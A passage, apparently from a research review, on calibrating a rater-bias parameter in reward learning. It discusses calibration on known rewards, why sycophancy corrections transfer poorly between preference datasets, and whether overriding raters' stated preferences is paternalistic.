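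Ghosal and colleagues tested a version of this reply by calibrating κ on rewards they had assigned to people. Twenty calibration responses reduced the loss from 37% to 11% in the case with two biases. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias for a similar purpose.

The weak point of calibrating κ on known rewards is the assumption that people err in the same way on questions nobody can check. Ghosal and colleagues found that the fitted κ hardly changed from one reward to another for a short-sighted person, so the calibration carried over well, but that κ changed a lot for an over-optimistic person. When the optimism was extreme, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally badly, so fitting κ could not identify the right one.

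Corrections for sycophancy may not carry over well between datasets either. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, raters favoured agreement with false claims about morals or relationships far more strongly on Chatbot Arena than in Anthropic's dataset. A correction based on one dataset would be badly wrong for the other. Developers would need trusted answers from the same kind of raters, on the same kind of questions, as the rest of their data.

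Some questions have no trusted answer, such as how blunt a piece of personal advice should be. A developer who treats raters' preference for gentle advice as a bias is deciding what those raters ought to want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences can be paternalistic, but defend their method on the grounds that it corrects only errors that psychologists have studied for decades.
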